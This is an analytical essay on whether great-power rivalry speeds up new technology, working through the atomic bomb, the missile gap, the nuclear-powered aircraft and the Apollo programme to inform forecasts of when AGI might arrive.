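# Does great-power rivalry speed up new technology? Historical cases and what they mean for AGI forecasts

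## The claim that rivalry speeds up technology

Great-power rivalry is sustained competition for power or prestige between leading states, with or without war. Many historians, officials and forecasters believe that it speeds up new technology. Their usual examples are the atomic bomb, which the United States built during the Second World War while its scientists feared a German one, and the 1969 Moon landing, the climax of the space race with the Soviet Union. American politicians now describe AI development as a race with China, and some forecasters assume that this race will speed up progress when they estimate how soon AI will match skilled people.

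The claim is that when two powers compete over a frontier technology, it arrives earlier than it would have without the competition. A frontier technology is one that nobody has yet made work, or that only the most advanced programmes can make work. Records show when the technology arrived, but anyone who makes the claim has to estimate when it would have arrived without the competition. The estimate may show that competition made no difference or delayed the technology. The claim also depends on what counts as arrival, because a first demonstration can come decades before regular use, and competition may speed up the demonstration without speeding up anything after it.

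Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Forecasters use different thresholds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses two tests. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives when an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Its "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" has to beat top human experts at virtually every task. A date forecast for one test doesn't apply to another, so a forecast means little unless its author names the test.

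A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive, given as probabilities over a range of dates. Readers often mistake it for a prediction of a single year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI when they described a path to it in *AI 2027*, but their medians (the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving) were somewhat later. They added a note in November 2025 to clear up the misunderstanding.

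Forecasters need to settle the rivalry question because the forecast dates are now close and the forecasts rest on political assumptions. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected their Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that the stronger system would come before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work by much. Whether governments would agree to slow it depends partly on what each thinks the other is doing. A forecast that extends the recent pace of progress already includes whatever rivalry has contributed to that pace, so adding extra speed for "the race" may count the same effect twice. Only a change in the rivalry, or an effect that has yet to show, justifies moving the date.

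### How rivalry could bring a date forward

The most obvious way rivalry can speed up technology is through funding. The economist Vernon Ruttan pointed out in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) that radically new technologies usually need decades of support before they make money, and that private investors seldom wait even ten years. A rival can make a legislature more patient. Seth Center and Emma Bates give an example in *Tech-Politik* (2019), a history brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The US National Science Foundation had a budget of $3.5 million in 1952, and Congress kept its funding low until the foundation published a detailed study of Soviet scientific training in 1955. Congress then gave it $40 million.

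Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* estimates how far government spending could speed up the growth of AI training runs. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, and NASA took about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo Moon programme. Spending at NASA's peak share, about $244 billion a year for three years, would pay for a training run of roughly 10<sup>29</sup> calculations, thousands of times more than GPT-4 needed and about two years ahead of the trend. The estimate covers only the size of a training run, so it doesn't mean that AGI would arrive two years sooner. American companies have since begun to spend hundreds of billions of dollars of their own money on data centres, so a government that matched Apollo today would add less than the calculation suggests.

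Rivalry can also speed up decisions, because people who fear losing accept more risk, such as skipping tests or starting to build before the design is finished. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (AI whose goals do not quite match its users'). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar pressure in Congress, where members of both parties judge any AI rule by whether it would handicap the United States against China. It is hard to know how much time this saves. Skipping a safety review saves the weeks or months it would have taken, but one serious accident can cause a longer delay.

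A well-funded programme can save time by trying several approaches at once. Suppose three methods look equally promising, only one will work, and each takes two years to try. Trying them one after another takes four years on average to succeed, while trying all three together takes two. The parallel programme pays for three attempts instead of an average of two, so it finishes two years sooner on average for 50% more money. Running the attempts in parallel brings no success sooner if none of the methods can work. Only rich programmes can afford this approach. According to the CSIS account, the Soviet Union had to concentrate its research because it could not afford to spread it as the Americans did.

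The last way rivalry speeds up technology is by guaranteeing a buyer. In the late 1940s engineers at Boeing wanted to develop a jet airliner, but early sales looked unlikely to cover the cost. An Air Force order for a jet tanker solved the problem, and Boeing went on to build the 707. Ruttan found the same pattern on a larger scale in semiconductors, where defence and defence-related orders made up almost 80% of sales as late as 1960. Such orders let manufacturers learn by producing, which lowered costs before ordinary customers had any reason to buy.

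### How rivalry could push a date back

Secrecy slows research because people cannot build on results they never see. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A government that regarded AI as a weapon would have good reason to block the publication of similar work. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to promote secrecy, though they worry more about losing public debate about risk than about losing ideas. Secret projects can still succeed. On Corona, the first American spy-satellite programme, the head of the CIA at first required all details to be passed on by word of mouth, yet the satellites were returning photographs by August 1960.

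Rivals who hide their results solve the same problem twice, without the benefit of the parallel approaches described above, in which teams try different methods and share what they find. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later, so its engineers had spent part of that time finding what others already knew. Arbel and Tokson instead emphasize that once o1 showed the method worked, competitors knew what to aim for, so the leader's speed also speeds up the followers. If they are right, duplication wastes months in AI but might waste years in a field with better-kept secrets.

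States also deny each other parts and knowledge. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes slowing competitors as one of the two priorities that racing implies, alongside removing brakes on one's own work. The United States has tried to slow China since October 2022 with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Denial delays the rival, but it delays the technology itself only if the rival would have got there first or the leader would have learned from the rival's work. Denial can also backfire by pushing the excluded states to cooperate. Germany and the Soviet Union, both shut out of the order that followed the First World War, traded technology with each other, and with German help Soviet industry went from making no aircraft to supplying the world's largest air force within 15 years.

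Finally, a contest can lock talent and money into the wrong design. In 1950 the US Navy chose a light-water reactor for its first nuclear submarine, which led directly to the design of the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Seven prototype commercial plants with various cooling systems were running in 1962, but by the middle of the decade, Ruttan writes, experimentation was over and two light-water designs were the industry standard. Expansion stopped at the end of the 1970s, amid safety concerns and costs the reactors could not cover. The Navy's order had given nuclear power a guaranteed buyer but also narrowed the range of designs. Soviet officials made a similar mistake in computing during the 1960s, when they thought they were falling behind and dropped broad research to copy IBM's System/360 machines. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, warns that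 if an AI race hits a plateau, disappointment may deprive other lines of research that experts had rated more highly of support.

### Who believes what

Ruttan made the fullest case that outside threats drive innovation. He studied aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries, and concluded that each would have come substantially later without military research funding and purchases. He reached this view reluctantly, after writing a book on technology and growth that gave the military no particular attention. The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor has since built a general theory of national innovation around outside threats.

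Two things weaken Ruttan's case as a guide to AGI. All six of his technologies succeeded, so they cannot show how often military backing fails. He also thought it unlikely that military buying would again produce revolutionary technologies without a major war, because defence had become a much smaller part of the American economy.

Other writers accept that rivalry frees up money but doubt that the money is well directed. The historians CSIS consulted found the usual story of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, too simple. The United States could have launched a satellite a year earlier if the president had made it a priority, and draft plans already existed for most of the education and research measures that followed. On this reading, Sputnik sped up the legislation far more than the ideas behind it. The same historians traced Soviet science to investments that began decades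 before the Cold War, which makes it harder to credit the rivalry for Soviet achievements. Some critics of an AI race also object to secrecy. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would force the work to proceed quickly and out of public view.

A third group says that the AI race is partly a story told by people who profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces that story through advertisements, lobbying and defence contracts. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report it cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and its government has made no concerted move to pool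 computing power. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, but they rely in part on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two accounts are not independent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) locates the real race among companies, most of them American. If that is correct, commercial competition sets the pace and would continue to do so even if the two governments ended their rivalry.

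A false belief in a race can still change when AGI arrives. Legislators who believe China is racing to build AGI will vote for funding and lighter regulation even if it isn't, and China may respond with its own programme. Arbel and Tokson warn of such a self-fulfilling race, as does Mateusz.

The policy debate over AI does little to settle whether rivalry speeds up technology, because both sides assume that it does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that Washington would be debating an AGI Manhattan Project by about 2026 or 2027, and a congressional commission proposed one in 2024. Opponents reply that racing is dangerous because it is fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by its aim, which is to speed up one's own development and reach AGI first, so a state can race without reaching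 AGI any sooner.

### Why two famous successes are not enough

The Manhattan Project and Apollo dominate the argument because they are easy to picture. Each had a rival, a government in charge, an enormous budget and a clear ending. The White House's 2025 AI plan invokes the space race. People remember these two programmes because they worked. If only one crash programme in five reached its goal, ten programmes would still produce two well-known successes and eight failures that few people could name. A fair test has to select cases by whether states competed over the technology, regardless of the outcome. Even a successful programme doesn't show how long the technology would have taken without the rivalry. A bomb or a Moon landing also has a clear finish, which Arbel and Tokson argue AI lacks.

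The checks on this claim start with the atomic bomb and when it would have been built anyway. The next three cases cover whether effort outlasts the race (crewed spaceflight), whether anyone will pay for the result (supersonic airliners) and whether the reason for urgency lasts (synthetic fuels). Three more cover whether money is the obstacle (fusion power), the effects of military orders and trade bans (Cold War computing) and whether known methods can reach the goal (the machine intelligence programmes of the 1980s). The last checks are statistical studies, a measurement of today's US–China rivalry and a calculation in months.

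## Estimating when a technology would have come anyway: the atomic bomb

Historians have documented the atomic bomb thoroughly, which makes it a good case for working out a method to use in the later ones. The method estimates when a technology would have reached some milestone had there been no contest (the date without rivalry) and subtracts the date when it actually did. The result is the time gained. If a technology arrived in 1945 and would otherwise have arrived in 1950, the time gained is five years. A negative figure means that rivalry caused a delay.

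### Choosing the milestone

A milestone can be the first demonstration that a technology works, the point when people rely on it routinely, or the point when it does a job more cheaply than the alternatives.

The first demonstration of the bomb was on 16 July 1945, when the United States tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert. Regular use, which for a weapon means an arsenal, followed quickly. By the end of 1945, the reactors at Hanford in Washington State could supply plutonium for a new bomb about every ten days (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*).

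The date when the bomb became cost-effective is harder to determine. The British MAUD Committee (1941), physicists the government had asked whether a bomb was possible, expected it to be considerably cheaper than ordinary explosives for the damage it did. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, doubts that it was. He thinks that, even without development costs, one more plutonium bomb probably cost more than TNT of the same power, though it may have been cheaper counting the bombers needed to carry the TNT.

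Nuclear reactors show how far apart a technology's milestones can be. The first self-sustaining reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, but twenty years later the United States had only seven prototype commercial plants, according to Ruttan's history. A forecaster who dates nuclear power by the Chicago reactor will conclude that the war sped it up a lot, but may find little or no gain if they date it by the first power station to produce electricity more cheaply than coal. Choosing the milestone before looking at the dates is safer because it reduces the temptation to pick whichever one suits the argument. The estimate below uses the first bomb test as its milestone.

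### From fission to the first test

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. Within months physicists in several countries had realised that the split also frees neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. There were two ways to turn this into a bomb. One was to separate out uranium-235, the 0.7% of natural uranium that sustains an explosion. This is slow and expensive because uranium-235 is chemically identical to the rest. The other was to make plutonium in a reactor and extract it chemically.

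In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, calculated that a uranium-235 bomb would need pounds rather than tons of material. Their memorandum led to the MAUD Committee. In its July 1941 report, the committee estimated that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a £5 million plant could make three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

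The United States had started before Britain but had done less. Albert Einstein's letter of August 1939 had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb, but by early 1941 the government's Uranium Committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) doubts that the United States would have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945 if the government had kept to that view. The British report changed it, though the report nearly went unread. The head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had answered.

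In September 1942 the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge and gave the work top priority. The Manhattan Project became the model of a crash programme, a state project that uses money, priority and several parallel approaches to get results faster. Groves funded the uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel, along with several methods of separating uranium. Ord puts the total at $1.83 billion up to August 1945. The government had spent about $15 million in the three years before Groves arrived, and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, but because of high turnover, around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. Both kinds of bomb were ready within days of each other, nearly three years after Groves's appointment.

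### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe the date without rivalry, but four kinds of evidence narrow it down.

The most direct evidence is how far other programmes had got, and in the summer of 1945 no other country was close. German physicists had never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project, and Japan's effort had grown to about 100 researchers. The Soviet project employed perhaps 1,000 people, and the historian David Holloway points out that in May 1945 its leaders were asking Stalin for only another 400 (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Without the American crash programme, then, nobody would have tested a bomb for several years.

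The war also held back some of the slower programmes. Soviet work almost stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, German leaders ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war, and the Army gave up its uranium project. Both programmes may well have been further along by 1945 if their countries had been at peace.

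The second kind of evidence is the date by which the necessary science and materials existed, and it makes the bomb look less dependent on the war. Wellerstein thinks that if Hahn's team had not found fission, somebody else soon would have, since groups in France and California were doing similar experiments. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence thought American scientists had been within weeks of finding it. By the middle of 1941 scientists had also made plutonium and shown that it would undergo fission. The remaining tasks were mostly industrial work and the design of the bomb itself. Ord estimates that scientific research accounted for only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost. About 60% of the budget went to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee complex that separated uranium.

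That cost would have been far lower for a country that waited until the late 1950s. The Americans gave up on separating uranium with centrifuges during the war because the machines kept failing. Afterwards, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made them work with changes that Ord calls relatively minor, and the improved centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the rival methods. Popp and colleagues are less inclined to call this easy, and credit today's centrifuges to materials research that took many years.

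The third kind of evidence is predictions by informed people. The most useful ones date from before the race, because later forecasts already assume a crash effort. In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that a bomb would be impossible without turning the United States into one huge factory. The Uranium Committee's view in early 1941 was similar, if milder. By November 1941 the National Academy of Sciences (1941) was advising the government that fission bombs might dominate warfare within a few years. The assessment changed because the Americans had learned what the British had worked out and were now assuming that someone would fund a bomb.

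Such forecasts can miss by years in either direction. The MAUD Committee's forecast was more than a year and a half too early, and its estimate of the plant's cost was less than a fortieth of what the Americans eventually paid. American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, as Steury (2005) describes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. The CIA's first estimate, made in 1946, gave a range of 1950 to 1953. Analysts later settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and repeated it on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. They had assumed that a shortage of uranium ore would slow the Soviet project, and they had based their timetable on the American one. They had also learned that a chemical plant in East Germany was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month, which pointed to uranium production on a far larger scale, but they trusted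 the geological surveys instead.

### What the Soviet bomb shows

The last kind of evidence is how soon other countries reached the same milestone independently. If several do so within a few years of the winner, the winner probably gained little time. After the United States, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. But these programs were not fully independent of the American one. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and Hiroshima had shown every government that a bomb was possible, which removed the risk of paying for one that might not work at all.

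The Soviet case has been studied most closely, and it was the least independent of the four. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, gave the Soviet Union detailed design documents. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the device the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was an exact copy of the American one. Ord reports the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Soviet scientists also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought had saved a year on the first reactor.

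The American bomb also sped up the Soviet one by prompting Stalin to make it a priority. A spy had sent the British conclusions to Moscow in the autumn of 1941, but Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Soviet intelligence, suspected a trick, and nobody acted on them. Stalin set up a small project in 1942, after other reports told him of German work on a bomb. He ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense, though the country had just lost some 26 million people in the war. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the stolen secrets, but more slowly.

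If the time saved by spying and by captured uranium can be added together, a Soviet crash programme that began in 1945 without them would have produced a bomb in about 1951 or 1952. It would probably have come sooner, because the project could work on its reactor and its bomb design at the same time, so the savings overlap. More important, without Hiroshima there might have been no crash programme in 1945. The 1949 Soviet test is therefore a poor guide to when a bomb would have come in a world without rivalry.

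### A range for the bomb

The estimate depends on what "no contest" removes. One version keeps the war but removes the fear of a German bomb. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that Washington would have rejected a very expensive project that was no help against Germany, because its strategy put Europe first. If the Americans had returned to the idea when the war ended and worked as hard as they did under Groves, they would have had a bomb in about 1949, after three years or so. This is the early end of the range, since a peacetime government would have had little reason to spend at that rate.

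The other counterfactual removes both the Second World War and the Cold War. Countries would still have wanted reactors. The MAUD Committee noted in 1941 that the Americans were putting most of their effort into nuclear energy rather than a bomb. Reactors that burn natural uranium produce plutonium, a bomb material, as a byproduct, and cheaper centrifuges were on the way. Any industrial state that wanted a bomb could probably have had one by about 1960. This late estimate is less certain than the early one because it assumes that some state would have wanted a bomb, and in a peaceful enough world perhaps none would have.

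So without rivalry the bomb would have come between roughly 1949 and 1960, which means rivalry sped it up by 4 to 15 years. Critics of an AI race have suggested a gain of perhaps a decade, near the middle of that range. A single figure would hide the most important disagreement, which is over how much a government would have paid for the bomb with no enemy in view. The gain is closer to 4 years if states readily buy expensive weapons in peacetime, and closer to 15 if they buy them only when frightened.

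Even at the low end this is a large gain, though the basic science was ready. The war did little to bring forward the discovery of fission, but rivalry brought forward the spending on a problem that physicists already had good reason to think they could solve.

### The rival who was not racing

The scientists who urged the United States to build a bomb believed they were racing Germany, which had discovered fission, set up a secret uranium project in 1939 and captured the world's main heavy-water plant, in Norway. (Heavy water slows neutrons down, which helps a reactor run.) But the race was largely imaginary. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. No German physicist produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no sound estimate to base a decision on. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, concluded that a bomb was out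 of reach and turned to the V-2 rocket. The V-2 eventually cost 2 billion marks, compared with about 10 million for Germany's whole wartime nuclear programme.

Historians still disagree about how mistaken the fear of a German bomb was. Ord thinks the threat was serious even with hindsight, because Germany could pay for the V-2 and had political support for nuclear work earlier than the Americans did. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany's wartime economy could not have produced a uranium bomb. They think it could have produced a few plutonium bombs only if a determined project had begun by about mid-1940, and that even then success was very unlikely. At that point Germany had just beaten France and saw no need for a bomb. The two accounts disagree mainly about what Germany could have done, rather than what it did. The wartime fear is still sometimes repeated as fact. In 2005 Steury wrote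 that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, had been on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

The Allies could have learned some of this at the time. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in their own journals during the war, which suggested that they had time to spare. Peierls read the German literature in the early years and found it reassuring. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, saw a German paper that appeared to show ignorance of a decisive point, though he warned that it might be a trick. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Groves as later saying that anything short of assuming a full German effort would have been "unsound and dangerous". That was reasonable given what he knew in 1942. But the project spent about half its money in 1944, and by then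 the evidence suggested that Germany was not making a full effort.

The mistaken belief still led to a great deal of spending, but fear alone was not enough. Einstein had already warned about Germany in his 1939 letter, yet budgets stayed small for three years. Large sums came only after the British had shown that a bomb could be built during the war and after the United States had entered it. A forecaster who wants to know whether fear of a rival will speed up a technology should therefore ask whether officials believe the rival is a threat and whether they believe the technology will work in time to matter.

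Missiles followed a similar course in the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, later called the fear an illusion. Critics who apply these cases to AI think the scare may have brought missile building forward by about five years, though this estimate is rougher than the one for the bomb because it rests on when the Soviets began their own build-up. They conclude that governments should check whether a rival is racing before they race themselves, because racing against nobody still brings the dangerous technology closer.

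Work on the bomb continued after the German threat ended. The museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that in November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American intelligence mission called Alsos, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. By then the project had momentum, and its purpose had shifted towards use against Japan. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. The Soviet Union then replaced Germany as the rival, so we can't tell from the bomb alone what happens to a crash programme when rivalry ends.

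### Counting the races that nobody won

The Manhattan Project is famous because it succeeded, so drawing general conclusions from it risks selection bias. Even in the most intense rivalry in history, only one of the five great powers that worked on nuclear weapons during the war had a bomb by the end of it.

Races that produced nothing are harder to find because they left no famous machine behind. One example is the American attempt to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. In 1946 the Army Air Forces began work on a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling, and the Atomic Energy Commission later joined in. In 1956 engineers ran a jet engine on heat from a reactor on the ground. They also flew a working reactor dozens of times on a converted B-36 bomber, but ordinary engines drove the plane, and the reactor was there to test the shielding. The central difficulty was that enough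 shielding to protect the crew made the aircraft extremely heavy. Rivalry kept the program funded. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* falsely reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber.

President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme in March 1961. He told Congress that nearly 15 years and about $1 billion had gone into it and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. Missiles and aerial refuelling had made the aircraft unnecessary. The Cold War was close to its most dangerous point, and the United States continued to fund those alternatives because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

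For the bomb, the aircraft, and each case that follows, a forecaster should record four things: when the milestone was reached, an estimate of when it would have been reached without rivalry, how spending changed, and what happened when rivalry eased.

| | Atomic bomb | Nuclear-powered aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone date | First test, July 1945 | First flight on nuclear power: never reached |
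| Date without rivalry | About 1949 to 1960 | Unknown; nobody has built one since |
| Change in spending | From about $15 million in three years to more than $1.8 billion in the next three | From nothing to about $1 billion over 15 years |
| When rivalry eased | Work went on after Germany's defeat, and a new rival soon appeared | Rivalry did not ease; the money moved to missiles |

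## Does the effort outlast the race? Crewed spaceflight

The race to the Moon ended, unlike the race for the atomic bomb, which led straight into the Cold War. American astronauts landed on 20 July 1969, and five more crews landed after them. After Apollo 17 returned in December 1972, nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, for more than 53 years. This gap was a stall, a long period in which a technology does not advance past a milestone or loses an ability it had.

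This case therefore needs two milestones, the first crewed landing and regular use, meaning crews going to the Moon year after year. Rivalry may have greatly sped up the first landing without bringing regular use any closer.

### How the Moon became the goal

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957 and sent up a dog a month later. The first American attempt to launch a satellite, that December, exploded on the launch pad. President Eisenhower set up NASA in 1958, but he would not spend heavily on prestige. NASA's ten-year plan, sent to Congress in early 1960, scheduled a crewed flight around the Moon for the second half of the decade and a landing for some time after 1970. In December 1960 a panel of Eisenhower's science advisers estimated that a landing might come in about 1975. They estimated that the flight around the Moon would cost about $8 billion and the landing $26–38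 billion more. Eisenhower declined, and his last budget left out the money to develop the spacecraft NASA had already named Apollo.

Kennedy also put off a decision on Apollo during his first weeks in office. Then, on 12 April 1961, Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, and within a week an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space project with dramatic results that the United States could win. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket team, answered that the Soviet Union would probably be first to reach any goal short of a Moon landing, because it already had more powerful rockets. A landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets were flying, which would wipe out most of their lead. Von Braun thought a crash programme could achieve a landing by 1967 or 1968. Kennedy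 announced the goal on 25 May, when American astronauts had spent a total of fifteen minutes in space.

So the contest did more than speed up an existing plan. Kennedy chose a landing because it was a distant enough goal for the Americans to catch up. In a private, recorded meeting in November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that beating the Russians to the Moon had to come before the agency's other aims, and said, "I'm not that interested in space."

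As with the German bomb, the Americans were for a time racing a rival that had not committed to the same goal. Soviet engineers were designing large rockets, but their government did not approve a crewed Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech.

### The money

NASA's share of federal spending rose about fivefold in the five years after Kennedy's decision. The government's fiscal year then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1966 began in July 1965.

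| Fiscal year | NASA's share of federal spending | Events in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 0.1% | Sputnik |
| 1959 | 0.2% | NASA opens |
| 1960 | 0.5% | Ten-year plan puts a landing after 1970 |
| 1961 | 0.9% | Gagarin's flight; Kennedy's decision |
| 1962 | 1.2% | John Glenn orbits the Earth |
| 1963 | 2.3% | NASA settles how to reach the Moon |
| 1964 | 3.5% | Johnson succeeds Kennedy |
| 1965 | 4.3% | Soviet government approves a landing |
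| 1966 | 4.4% | Spending peaks |
| 1967 | 3.4% | Fire kills the Apollo 1 crew |
| 1968 | 2.7% | First flight of the Saturn V Moon rocket |
| 1969 | 2.3% | Apollo 8 orbits the Moon |
| 1970 | 1.9% | First landing; NASA cancels Apollo 20 |
| 1971 | 1.6% | NASA cancels two more landings |
| 1972 | 1.5% | Nixon approves the Space Shuttle |
| 1973 | 1.3% | Last landing |
| 1974 | 1.2% | Soviet Union halts its Moon rocket |
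| 1975 | 1.0% | Share is back near its 1961 level |

NASA's funding peaked three years before the Moon landing. By then the agency had paid for most of the factories, test stands and launch pads, and Congress was looking for savings to cover the Vietnam War and Johnson's social programmes. A project can lose political support and still reach its goal if the most expensive work is already done.

### When a landing would have come anyway

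The plans from 1960 give the earliest plausible date for a Moon landing without the race. They were all made after Sputnik, so they already include some effect of the rivalry, but before Kennedy decided to race to the Moon. The science advisers estimated 1975, which would mean the race sped up the landing by about six years. But 1975 was when engineers thought they could do it if a president agreed to pay, and the president who received the estimate had refused.

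A rough calculation from budgets gives later dates. Apollo cost about $26 billion, counting all six landings. In the early 1970s, with the race over, NASA's whole budget settled at about $3.3 billion a year. If the agency had put $1.5 billion a year into a landing from 1961, it would have needed about 17 years to spend the same sum, which points to 1978. But the $3.3 billion budget was a legacy of Apollo. Eisenhower's final request for NASA was about $1.1 billion. At half of that each year, reaching Apollo's total would have taken 47 years, which points to 2008. These estimates leave out inflation and the cost of keeping engineers on the payroll for longer, which would make the dates later, and cheaper computers and better materials, which would make them earlier.

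Other countries' records do little to narrow this down. The Soviet Union tried only because the Americans were trying, and gave up. No other country has landed a crew on the Moon in the 57 years since the first landing, although several could have afforded a slow programme. Without a contest, the first landing might still not have happened.

Without the race, the first Moon landing might have come anywhere from about 1975 to some date after 2030, so the race would have brought it forward by between six and more than sixty years. The later half of that range seems more likely, because Eisenhower's view was close to the normal one and governments went back to it as soon as the race was won. A Moon landing also had few uses apart from prestige and science, whereas the bomb's military uses were so obvious that somebody would have wanted one eventually.

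The state of the technology also limited what Kennedy's money could do. Work on the F-1, the engine that powered the Saturn V's first stage, had begun in the 1950s. Without that early work, the Moon landing would probably have missed its end-of-decade deadline, however much Congress spent after 1961.

### Three choices made for speed

The most consequential choice was the route. NASA first assumed that one enormous rocket, Nova, would send a whole spacecraft to the Moon's surface and back. Von Braun's team preferred to launch two smaller rockets and join or refuel their loads in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, argued for a third method, lunar orbit rendezvous, in which the crew would leave their main ship circling the Moon, go down in a small lander, and come back up to meet it. Many colleagues thought it reckless to attempt a docking so far from Earth.

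Houbolt's method saved propellant by leaving the Apollo capsule in lunar orbit. A spacecraft's starting mass equals its final mass multiplied by e<sup>Δv/u</sup>, where Δv is the total change in speed and u is the exhaust speed. Going down from lunar orbit and back up takes a Δv of about 3.8 kilometres per second, and the lander's exhaust speed was about 3 kilometres per second, so each tonne that makes the round trip needs about 2.5 tonnes of propellant. The capsule, with the heat shield it needed for the return to Earth, weighed a little under 6 tonnes. Leaving it in orbit saved around 14 tonnes of propellant, nearly the weight of the entire lander, and allowed a single Saturn V to carry everything. Von Braun accepted Houbolt's method in June 1962 because he thought it had the best chance of meeting Kennedy's deadline.

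The drawback was that Apollo left nothing in space for later missions to use. The lander held two people for about three days at most. Assembly in Earth orbit would have forced NASA to learn how to join and refuel large craft there, skills that would also have been useful for a space station or a trip to Mars. Refuelling in orbit still has to be worked out for one of the two landers that NASA hopes to use in 2028.

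NASA also discarded all of the 111-metre Saturn V except the capsule on every flight. Designing a reusable rocket would have taken too long to meet the deadline. Single-use rockets suit a well-funded programme that needs about a dozen launches, but each mission still needed a new rocket after budgets fell.

The last choice was to test all the rocket's stages together. Von Braun's engineers had planned to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages, then add the real ones one at a time. In late 1963 George Mueller, the new head of NASA's crewed flights, ordered them to fly the complete rocket from the first launch. The first Saturn V worked almost perfectly in November 1967. The second shook violently and lost two engines, but the third carried the crew of Apollo 8 to the Moon in December 1968. Testing the stages together saved several launches, but it worked because NASA had first fired each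 complete stage on the ground, using huge test stands and a large permanent staff. Those became fixed costs that a smaller programme could not afford.

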